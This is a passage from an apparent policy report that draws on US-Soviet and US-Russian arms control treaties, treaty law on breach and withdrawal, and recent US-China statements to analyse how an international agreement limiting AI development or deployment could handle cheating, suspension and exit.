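The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would fear losing its ability to retaliate and would build more missiles. From 1974 the treaty allowed each country one site with up to 100 interceptors. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Because large early-warning radars could also guide a nationwide defence, the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward.

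In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet side complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had openly violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

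During those six years the United States kept to the limit on interceptors. It could wait because the radar was unfinished and would have been of little use without interceptors, which would have taken years to build in full view of satellites. In the terms of the formal models, the response window was long. The United States also used the radar as leverage, refusing to conclude a treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviet Union dealt with it. But its own reading of the treaty was not always strict. From 1985 Reagan's officials claimed that the treaty allowed them to test space-based defences, an interpretation that many senators and the Soviet government rejected.

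President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without accusing Russia of a breach. On 13 December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice, saying the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue states". North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and many American officials expected Iran to follow. The treaty relied on two countries deterring each other, but the US government had come to worry about attacks from others. The treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002.

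Russia's immediate reaction was limited. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement, never in force, to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. The longer-term effect may have been greater. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2026) lists the American exit among the causes of arms control's decline. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) attributes Russia's new missiles partly to its leaders' belief that American defences could one day weaken their ability to retaliate, and partly to other factors such as prestige and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces.

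### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and made surprise visits to former bases until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. After that each side relied on its own intelligence.

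In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which the United States later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the accusation and said the missile's range was just below 500 kilometres.

American officials explained the alleged breach in 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to the United States, Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then at shorter ranges from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, they said, but together the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia made its own accusations, chiefly that the launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

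The United States spent years on diplomacy and sanctions before it threatened to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and Putin suspended Russia's obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a land-based cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

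The United States was interested in such missiles partly because of China, which had never joined the treaty. Most of China's land-based missiles had ranges that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. President Donald Trump named both China and Russia when he first announced the plan to withdraw, and the day after the treaty ended, the US defence secretary said he wanted to place such missiles in Asia. Russia's breach was probably enough to endanger the treaty, but nobody can say whether Washington would have stayed in if China had had no such missiles.

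Later events fit the American account. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in early 2026 confirmed Russia's use of the 9M729 in Ukraine. By then Russia had also dropped the moratorium it proposed after the treaty ended on deploying intermediate-range missiles, and had used a new one, the Oreshnik ballistic missile, against Ukraine.

### New START: keeping the numbers without the inspections

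New START, which entered into force in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. Strategic weapons are those that can reach the other country's homeland. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* explains that each bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, as did each warhead on a missile. The launcher limit included undeployed launchers to stop either country from keeping spares for a quick expansion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

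Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. They exchanged figures every six months and told each other whenever they moved or changed a missile. In all, they sent more than 10,000 such notices, The Moscow Times reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control treaties with enormous cuts in both arsenals, though the end of the Cold War also made large arsenals less useful.

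Verification came apart in stages:

- In March 2020 the two governments paused inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic.
- In August 2022, six months after Russia had invaded Ukraine, the United States wanted to resume. Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States.
- In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its numerical limits. Putin accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack the bases of Russia's strategic bombers, and called it absurd to let American inspectors see them.
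- In March 2023 the United States withheld its half-yearly figures, since Russia was no longer sending any. In June it also stopped sending notices about its missiles and cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

Both governments therefore kept the limits while dismantling the means of checking them. They also kept a 1988 agreement to warn each other of ballistic missile launches. In March 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) quoted a Russian deputy foreign minister as saying that all notices had stopped, but the minister corrected this the next day.

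The two sides disagreed about what the suspension was under treaty law. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) presents it as a response to unsatisfactory implementation of the treaty, while *Expiration of New START*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, treats it as a violation that had effectively ended the treaty.

Without inspections, the United States could no longer tell whether Russia was keeping its promise, though intelligence could still rule out a large breach. The last figures Russia sent, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Kristensen and colleagues quote the State Department's finding that Russia had probably not gone far above the limit in 2024 but may have exceeded it slightly for parts of the year.

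A few extra warheads would have changed little when each country already had more than 1,500. Replying in kind to the loss of inspections, while still observing the limits, kept a serious dispute from becoming an arms race. That took restraint on both sides, which was easier because neither had yet decided to expand its arsenal.

### What both sides have done since February 2026

New START could be extended only once, and the United States and Russia had used that extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep observing the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi also reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with neither in place.

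Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This is reciprocal compliance without a signed text, inspections or a promise from the other side. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia will reconsider in 2027.

The American objections were mostly about what the treaty left out. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and wanted a new agreement to address China's growing arsenal. He added that the United States could put stored warheads back into service if the president ordered it. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision and quotes Trump's complaint that Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty. That charge would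 fit Russia's refusal to allow inspections and share data, but it goes further than the State Department's finding for 2024 if Trump meant the warhead limit.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiation of New START, told senators that Russia might win a race to load more warheads if the United States began one. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60 percent. Rearming its bombers would take hours or days, loading its submarines would take months, and changing its land-based missiles would take years. The United States has a similar reserve, with only about 1,770 of its roughly 3,700 warheads deployed, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 the US Air Force test-fired a land-based missile with more than one unarmed warhead. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured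 In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* suggested that the military might go back to arming such missiles with several warheads each. New START had not prohibited such a test. But since the two countries no longer exchange figures, each has to judge by satellite and espionage whether the other is expanding its arsenal.

By October the United States and Russia had no formal limits, no tacit understanding and no negotiations about new limits, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!*. The United States wants China in any new agreement. A Kremlin spokesman said that month that talks must also take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. China, which has about 600 warheads compared with 5,000 for the United States, has long answered that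 the two largest powers should make deep cuts first.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, but that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first. Trump told an interviewer that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said after the summit that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions.

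### The dispute over renewed nuclear testing

The current informal halt to nuclear tests has lasted much longer than the one Eisenhower began. Russia, the United States and China all stopped testing between 1990 and 1996, and in 1996 the UN adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits every nuclear explosion. It has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). They include the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, as Kommersant explained in *Договор, не испытанный временем*. Countries have conducted fewer than a dozen tests in 30 years, and only North Korea has tested since 1998.

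At the end of October 2025 Trump ordered the US military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that nobody was sure what this meant, since the Department of Energy, not the military, tests nuclear warheads, and the order might have referred to missiles. Russia's defence minister nevertheless advised preparing immediately for full-scale tests. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it would take "appropriate countermeasures" if the United States or another signatory tested (Shorouk News, *موسكو تتوعد بإجراءات مضادة مناسبة*).

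The American case rests on accusations that China secretly set off an explosion of about 10 tons in June 2020 and that Russia has also conducted secret tests. Both countries deny it. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons, a hundred times the size of the alleged Chinese one. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, argued at the UN that the network therefore cannot verify a ban on explosions of any size, and that the US mission called the norm against testing an illusion created by "an unverifiable treaty".

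Russia has said that it will test if the United States does, so an American test in reply to a false accusation against China could end three decades of restraint. If the accusation is true, continued American restraint rewards a breach. But a 10-ton test may not be worth much to China, whereas a return to large tests would be. China has conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China has more left to learn. The experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use it to catch up.

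The 1988 experiment suggests a possible solution, and officials have discussed similar measures. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on detecting tests of any size. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that American and Chinese officials have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and possibly test sites. An American source said the idea came from China, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed it.

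### Breach, changed stakes and third parties

| Agreement | Means of checking | Breach or suspected breach | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Debris samples and seismometers | Two Soviet tests in November 1958 | Soviet Union resumed, with military and political motives |
| Threshold Test Ban, observed from 1976 | Seismometers, then on-site measurement | US charges based on disputed yield estimates | Still in force |
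| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Satellites | Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union admitted | US withdrew to defend against other countries |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | The 9M729 missile, which Russia denied was banned | US withdrew over the missile, with China also in mind |
| New START, 2011–26 | Inspections until 2020, data until 2023 | Russia's refusal of inspections and data | Expired; US wanted terms that covered China |

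Only the INF Treaty ended mainly over a detected breach, and even then the United States had a second motive and waited five years after publicly alleging the breach before withdrawing. The ABM Treaty and the moratorium both outlasted known Soviet actions against them, the Krasnoyarsk breach and the tests of November 1958, and ended later because the stakes had changed. A third party contributed to most of the endings: France gave the Soviet Union a grievance in 1961, North Korea and Iran motivated the American withdrawal in 2002, and China was a factor in 2019 and 2026.

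The repeated game helps explain why some governments cheated and others left openly. Secret cheating benefits a government only while the other side stays bound. The alleged Russian tests of the 9M729 fit this, since Russia gained a missile that the United States was still forbidden to build. The United States had no reason to cheat secretly when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002, because it wanted missile defences even if Russia built them too. Like Grant when he refused prisoner exchanges in 1864, it preferred no bargain to one that both sides kept, so inspections could not have kept it in the treaty.

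It is hard to generalise from these five cases because they involve the same two countries and affected one another. Russia, for example, dropped START II over the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Historians also know only about the breaches that were discovered. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for almost 20 years after signing it. Counting detected breaches would have made the convention look successful for most of that time. The five cases also leave out limits that rivals considered but never agreed to.

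Some of the conditions that helped these agreements survive would be missing from an AI pause. Both countries had so many warheads that a small breach could not decide a war, so the United States could spend six years disputing a radar. Under Gan's assumptions, a country has a year or less to answer an AI breakout. The stakes in an AI pause may also change faster. The spread of missiles took decades to undermine the ABM Treaty, while a third country or an unregulated developer could close a gap with the leading AI models within months. Gan's model contains only two countries, so it cannot show how the end date would move if a third country kept advancing.

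The yield dispute is a closer parallel to an AI agreement that limits models by their measured abilities. Both sides would need to accept the measurement, and a model's score can depend on how hard the testers try to draw out what it can do. Two governments using different methods could disagree about the same model, as American and Soviet seismologists disagreed about the same explosion. Testing one agreed model side by side, before either government makes an accusation, would give them a common reference. It would also be less of a burden than going without one for 14 years, as Washington and Moscow did.

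## How treaties provide for suspension, renegotiation and exit

New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, Russia and the United States never agreed on whether it had the right to do so. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets general rules for such gaps. China joined the convention in 1997, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. The rules would therefore apply to an AI treaty between China and the United States only where they count as customary law, meaning practice that states accept as binding. In *Terminating Treaties* (2012), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer calls it an open question whether the default rules on exit have that status.

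### Answering a breach

Under Article 60, if one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In an agreement to exchange test results, faking a result for a dangerous model would probably be a material breach, but sending a report a week late would hardly qualify.

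The injured state must first tell the other what it intends to do and why. If nobody objects within three months, it may go ahead, or sooner in cases of "special urgency". If the other side objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. A state can also lose its right to act if it knows of the breach and behaves as though the treaty were in good order. A government that prefers to wait, as the United States did over the Krasnoyarsk radar, therefore needs to keep protesting. Three months would be a long delay in an AI pause like Gan's, where the response window falls below six months by the end of the second year.

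Countermeasures are a quicker reply, in which an injured state temporarily breaks one of its own obligations to the offender to bring the offender back into line. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. A countermeasure doesn't require a material breach and leaves the treaty in force, but it has to stop once the offender complies. It must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered", and according to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a state that goes too far may itself become responsible for a wrong. If one government hid a single test report, its partner could probably withhold one too, but releasing a model that the agreement banned would be much harder to justify.

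A dispute over dams on the Danube shows how strictly judges can apply these rules. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams, but Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers. Czechoslovakia then built its own diversion canal. Hungary declared the treaty over in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that both had acted unlawfully and that the treaty was still in force. The court found the diversion out of proportion to Hungary's breach because it took 80 to 90 percent of the water from the shared stretch of the river. Hungary could not use the diversion to justify ending the treaty, because it had declared the treaty over five months earlier.

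### Protections that reciprocity cannot touch

Article 60 makes an exception for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them. A state may not mistreat prisoners because its enemy has done so, and the law of countermeasures contains the same limit. The Geneva Conventions also restrict exit, since a state that renounces them during a war remains bound until peace has come and the protected people have gone home.

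Governments don't always obey this rule, as the shackling dispute of 1942 showed, but it could still affect how they draft AI agreements. A promise that an officer will review every strike that might kill civilians could count as a humanitarian protection, whereas a promise to share test results almost certainly would not. If one text contained both, a government that suspended the whole text over a missing report might unlawfully suspend the protection of civilians too. Governments could avoid this by putting the two promises in separate texts.

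### Leaving because circumstances have changed

Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change passes several tests:

- The parties did not foresee it.
- The old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms the obligations that remain.
- The state that relies on it did not cause it by its own breach.

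Hungary also made this argument, citing the end of communism, the falling value of the project and new environmental knowledge. The Court rejected it and held that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses* that legal scholars disagree about whether the article works in practice.

Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it might if a country outside an AI agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. This would change the members' stakes. But Finke and others have already described the scenario, so negotiators would find it hard to claim later that they had not foreseen it. A shift in the lead between the two parties would be even easier to foresee.

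States ordinarily leave a treaty under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets them withdraw as the treaty's terms allow, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a state from withdrawing on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies the right. A state withdrawing under either exception must give at least 12 months' notice.

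Helfer describes Article 56 as an uneasy compromise. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting rules for the International Law Commission, proposed two lists of treaties without exit clauses. States could leave alliances, trade treaties and agreements on technical cooperation, but disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The lists divided the commission, so the final text omits them and refers instead to the parties' intentions and the treaty's nature. Under Waldock's lists, a government could leave an AI testing agreement that had no exit clause, since it resembles technical cooperation, but could not leave an agreement limiting AI development, which is closer to disarmament.

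None of this applies to political understandings. The convention covers written agreements between states that international law governs, so it excludes both the Shenzhen understanding on military AI and the White House accord with AI companies. A government can drop a political understanding overnight without breaking the law, and its partner can respond however it likes. This makes such understandings quick to adopt, but neither side can count on a notice period.

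### What negotiators put in their treaties

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty register. Sixty percent had a withdrawal clause, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Almost all of the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The most common notice periods were 12 months and six months, and notice was longer where members would be tempted to cheat. Governments that wanted to bind themselves more often required a waiting period of some years before any member could leave.

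In a later and larger sample, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of agreements. It found that 19 percent, including some of the same agreements, had escape clauses, which let a state set its obligations aside for a time without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) found fixed terms in more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

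These counts are better evidence of what negotiators choose than of what works. The main argument for such clauses is that a government that can get out of a bad bargain is more willing to sign and to accept stricter terms. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (a 2020 paper) points out that a long notice period also protects those who stay, because nobody can leave suddenly to exploit them. Fixed terms also give governments a way out. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely after seeing how it had worked.

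The argument against easy exit is that it invites governments to leave, or threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which gives their partners less reason to invest in the agreement. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a model in which the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation for the parties.

Gan's payoffs help show when each argument about exit clauses applies. A country that withdraws openly releases its rival from the agreement on the same day, so it gets the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it would get by cheating successfully. As long as restraint is worth 2.5 to it, an exit clause gives it no reason to leave. If its stakes change so that it prefers racing, the clause lets it leave lawfully instead of cheating, and its rival gets a warning. The clause does harm if a country can prepare in secret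 before giving notice, or can extract better terms by threatening to leave.

Withdrawal is uncommon in practice. Helfer found that states had left only 191, or 3.5 percent, of the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004. But a bilateral treaty, unlike most multilateral ones, ends when one party leaves.

### Finke's proposal for an AI limit

Finke asks when a limit on AI development should end, assuming that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model and that some less advanced countries have not joined. The paper surveys eight earlier cases.

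| Treaty | Term | Notice to withdraw | Who has withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936 at least | Two years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then unlimited | Three months | North Korea (disputed) |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
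| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and its Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, extendable | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year | Nobody |

Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but the treaty requires three. None of these treaties defines when its goal would be met and its limits could end. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early.

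Notice periods have delayed some withdrawals much more than others. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the waiting and notice periods delayed its exit until the day after the 2020 election. It was out for only 107 days before President Biden rejoined. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended that notice a day before it took effect. When it resumed its withdrawal in 2003, it declared that only one day of notice remained.

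Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four criteria, in order of importance: accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent in earlier treaties. An accurate condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Preserving sovereignty includes giving each member a plausible way out. A condition is verifiable if everyone can tell when it is met.

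| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
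| Conditions that members agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

No option rates high on both accuracy and verifiability, and Finke's recommendation combines several. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This gives a member that wants to resume development a strong position, because it can reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

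A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke would omit this clause if no outside country could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty is a weak precedent for having no exit, since Japan ended it by giving notice under its terms.

### Is four months the right notice?

The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which an outside country obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The members want to be free to train larger models by the time it opens. According to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier data centre in about four. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements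 in Koremenos and Nau's data.

To be free of its obligations by the time an outsider finishes building a data centre, a member needs a notice period no longer than the building time minus the time it takes to detect the site. If the outsider builds in four months and the members detect the site after one, the longest safe notice period is three months. If building takes 12 months and detection still takes one, it is 11 months. An outsider that rented existing data centres might give almost no warning.

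Members also need protection from each other, which calls for a longer notice period, because when one leaves, the rest need time to prepare to resume training. If that takes two months, as in one of Gan's variations, a notice period of two to three months would meet both needs in the four-month case. If it takes five months, no single notice period would meet both. Negotiators could then set a short period for withdrawal over an outsider's data centre and a longer one for withdrawal for any other reason.

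### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B agree on a deployment limit covering models that are good at hacking, with these terms:

1. For 24 months, neither country will allow anyone except a model's developer to use a model that scores above an agreed level on an agreed hacking test.
2. The two review the level in month 12, and either can call an extra review with 14 days' notice.
3. If one side suspects a breach, the other has 14 days to reply and let a joint team test the model.
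4. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the complaining side may stop sending its monthly compliance reports. After 30 more days it may allow use of a comparable model on the same scale.
5. It must end the suspension within seven days of the other side's return to compliance.
6. Either side may withdraw for any reason with three months' notice.

In month 7, a company in B starts selling access to a powerful model, and A notices immediately. If B lets the joint team test the model and the model scores below the agreed level, the matter ends within 14 days without either side suspending anything.

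If B refuses the test, A stops its reports on day 14 and allows a comparable model to be deployed on day 44. To see whether this deters B, suppose the yearly payoffs in Gan's table apply here, although they describe a pause. B gains 0.7 a year while it alone deploys, or 0.084 over 44 days. It loses 1.5 a year while both deploy, and 1.9 a year while it complies and A is still deploying. If B withdraws its model on day 50 and A takes seven days to follow, B loses only 0.061, so it gains overall by cheating briefly.

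A minimum suspension of 21 days would remove B's gain from a breach, whether B stopped at once or carried on. The general law of countermeasures would not provide this minimum, because it requires the injured side to end its countermeasures once the offender complies. The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to set its own rules for a breach, so A and B could write the minimum into term 4. If A might not notice a breach at all, the minimum would need to be longer.

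The two states should also agree not to publish a model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it, during a suspension. A company can switch off a model running on its own servers, but nobody can recall a published file. The Vienna Convention already requires states to avoid acts that would obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption, but naming publication explicitly would prevent an argument over whether it is such an act.

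Now suppose nobody cheats, but B's developers, who were six months behind when the countries signed, overtake A's in month 14. The limit then holds back B's best model more than A's. B cannot plausibly rely on Article 62, since the review clause shows that both sides expected AI to change. But it can call a review and ask, for example, to let vetted security teams use the models to find and fix flaws. A has a reason to accept, because B could otherwise leave.

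If B gives notice in month 14, it is free to leave in month 17. Under the 12-month notice in Article 56, it would have to wait until month 26, two months after the agreement had expired, which would make exit useless and cheating more attractive. The three months of warning have limited value for A, because both countries may deploy from the same day and B has the stronger model.

Expiry creates a similar problem. The agreement limits only deployment, so developers in both countries can spend two years building models they cannot sell, then release them all in month 24. Finke similarly worries that under fixed time limits, developers will use the final months to prepare for a surge. If A and B decided in month 18 whether to renew, they would have six months to agree on a gradual release.

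## What states have agreed about AI so far

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, so the treaty rules on breach and exit have not applied between them on this subject. Since 2024 the two governments have instead made statements, some in matching words and some in separate versions that barely overlap. None includes a way for either side to check that the other is keeping its promises.

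| Occasion | American account | Chinese account | What it obliges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Keeping a person in charge of nuclear use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No written statement on AI, but officials spoke of a "protocol" | The leaders agreed to launch an AI dialogue | Holding talks |
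| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" opening in November, and a channel for AI incidents | An AI dialogue with its "next round" in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Holding talks and setting up the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | Xi said AI must remain under human control | Unclear |

### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

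The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American controls on chip exports.

Analysts disagree about why the Geneva talks failed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, argue that the conversation drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both sides sent generalists, and that this is mainly why the channel did not survive the change of US president in 2025. The change of president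 may be enough to explain the failure, since the new administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks and cared more about chips.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only promise about AI that the two governments have made in the same terms. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. The governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each would have followed it anyway.

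The United States had adopted the rule that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. In May 2024 an American official invited China and Russia to match a commitment to this rule that the United States, Britain and France had already made. The Lima statement put China on record without requiring any change in American policy. At least on the American side, it was what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement, one that requires little beyond what a state would have done anyway.

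It would also allow, for example, software to assess whether an incoming attack was real and give a president five minutes to accept or reject its conclusion, because a person would still be making the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, one of the scholars surveyed in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun wants the two governments to agree on specific red lines and to bring in the other nuclear powers.

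### From a "protocol" to an alert channel

Official contact on AI resumed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and would not be released publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. A change in stakes can therefore bring rivals together, as well as drive them apart, when it makes them more afraid of a shared danger.

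Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Washington issued no parallel statement. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Asked on Fox News about joint guardrails, Trump replied "That could be" and added that it was hard to put guardrails on while competing. Guo, Bessent and Trump did not describe any signed text, although some websites have since reported that the leaders signed an AI safety pact in May.

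Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. The US and China discussed AI in September during trade negotiations in New York, and China's Commerce Ministry called this their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and this time both governments included AI in their written accounts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American account also includes both items, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the US administration had scheduled "inaugural" talks for November, whereas the Chinese release refers to the "next round".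 The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese release calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

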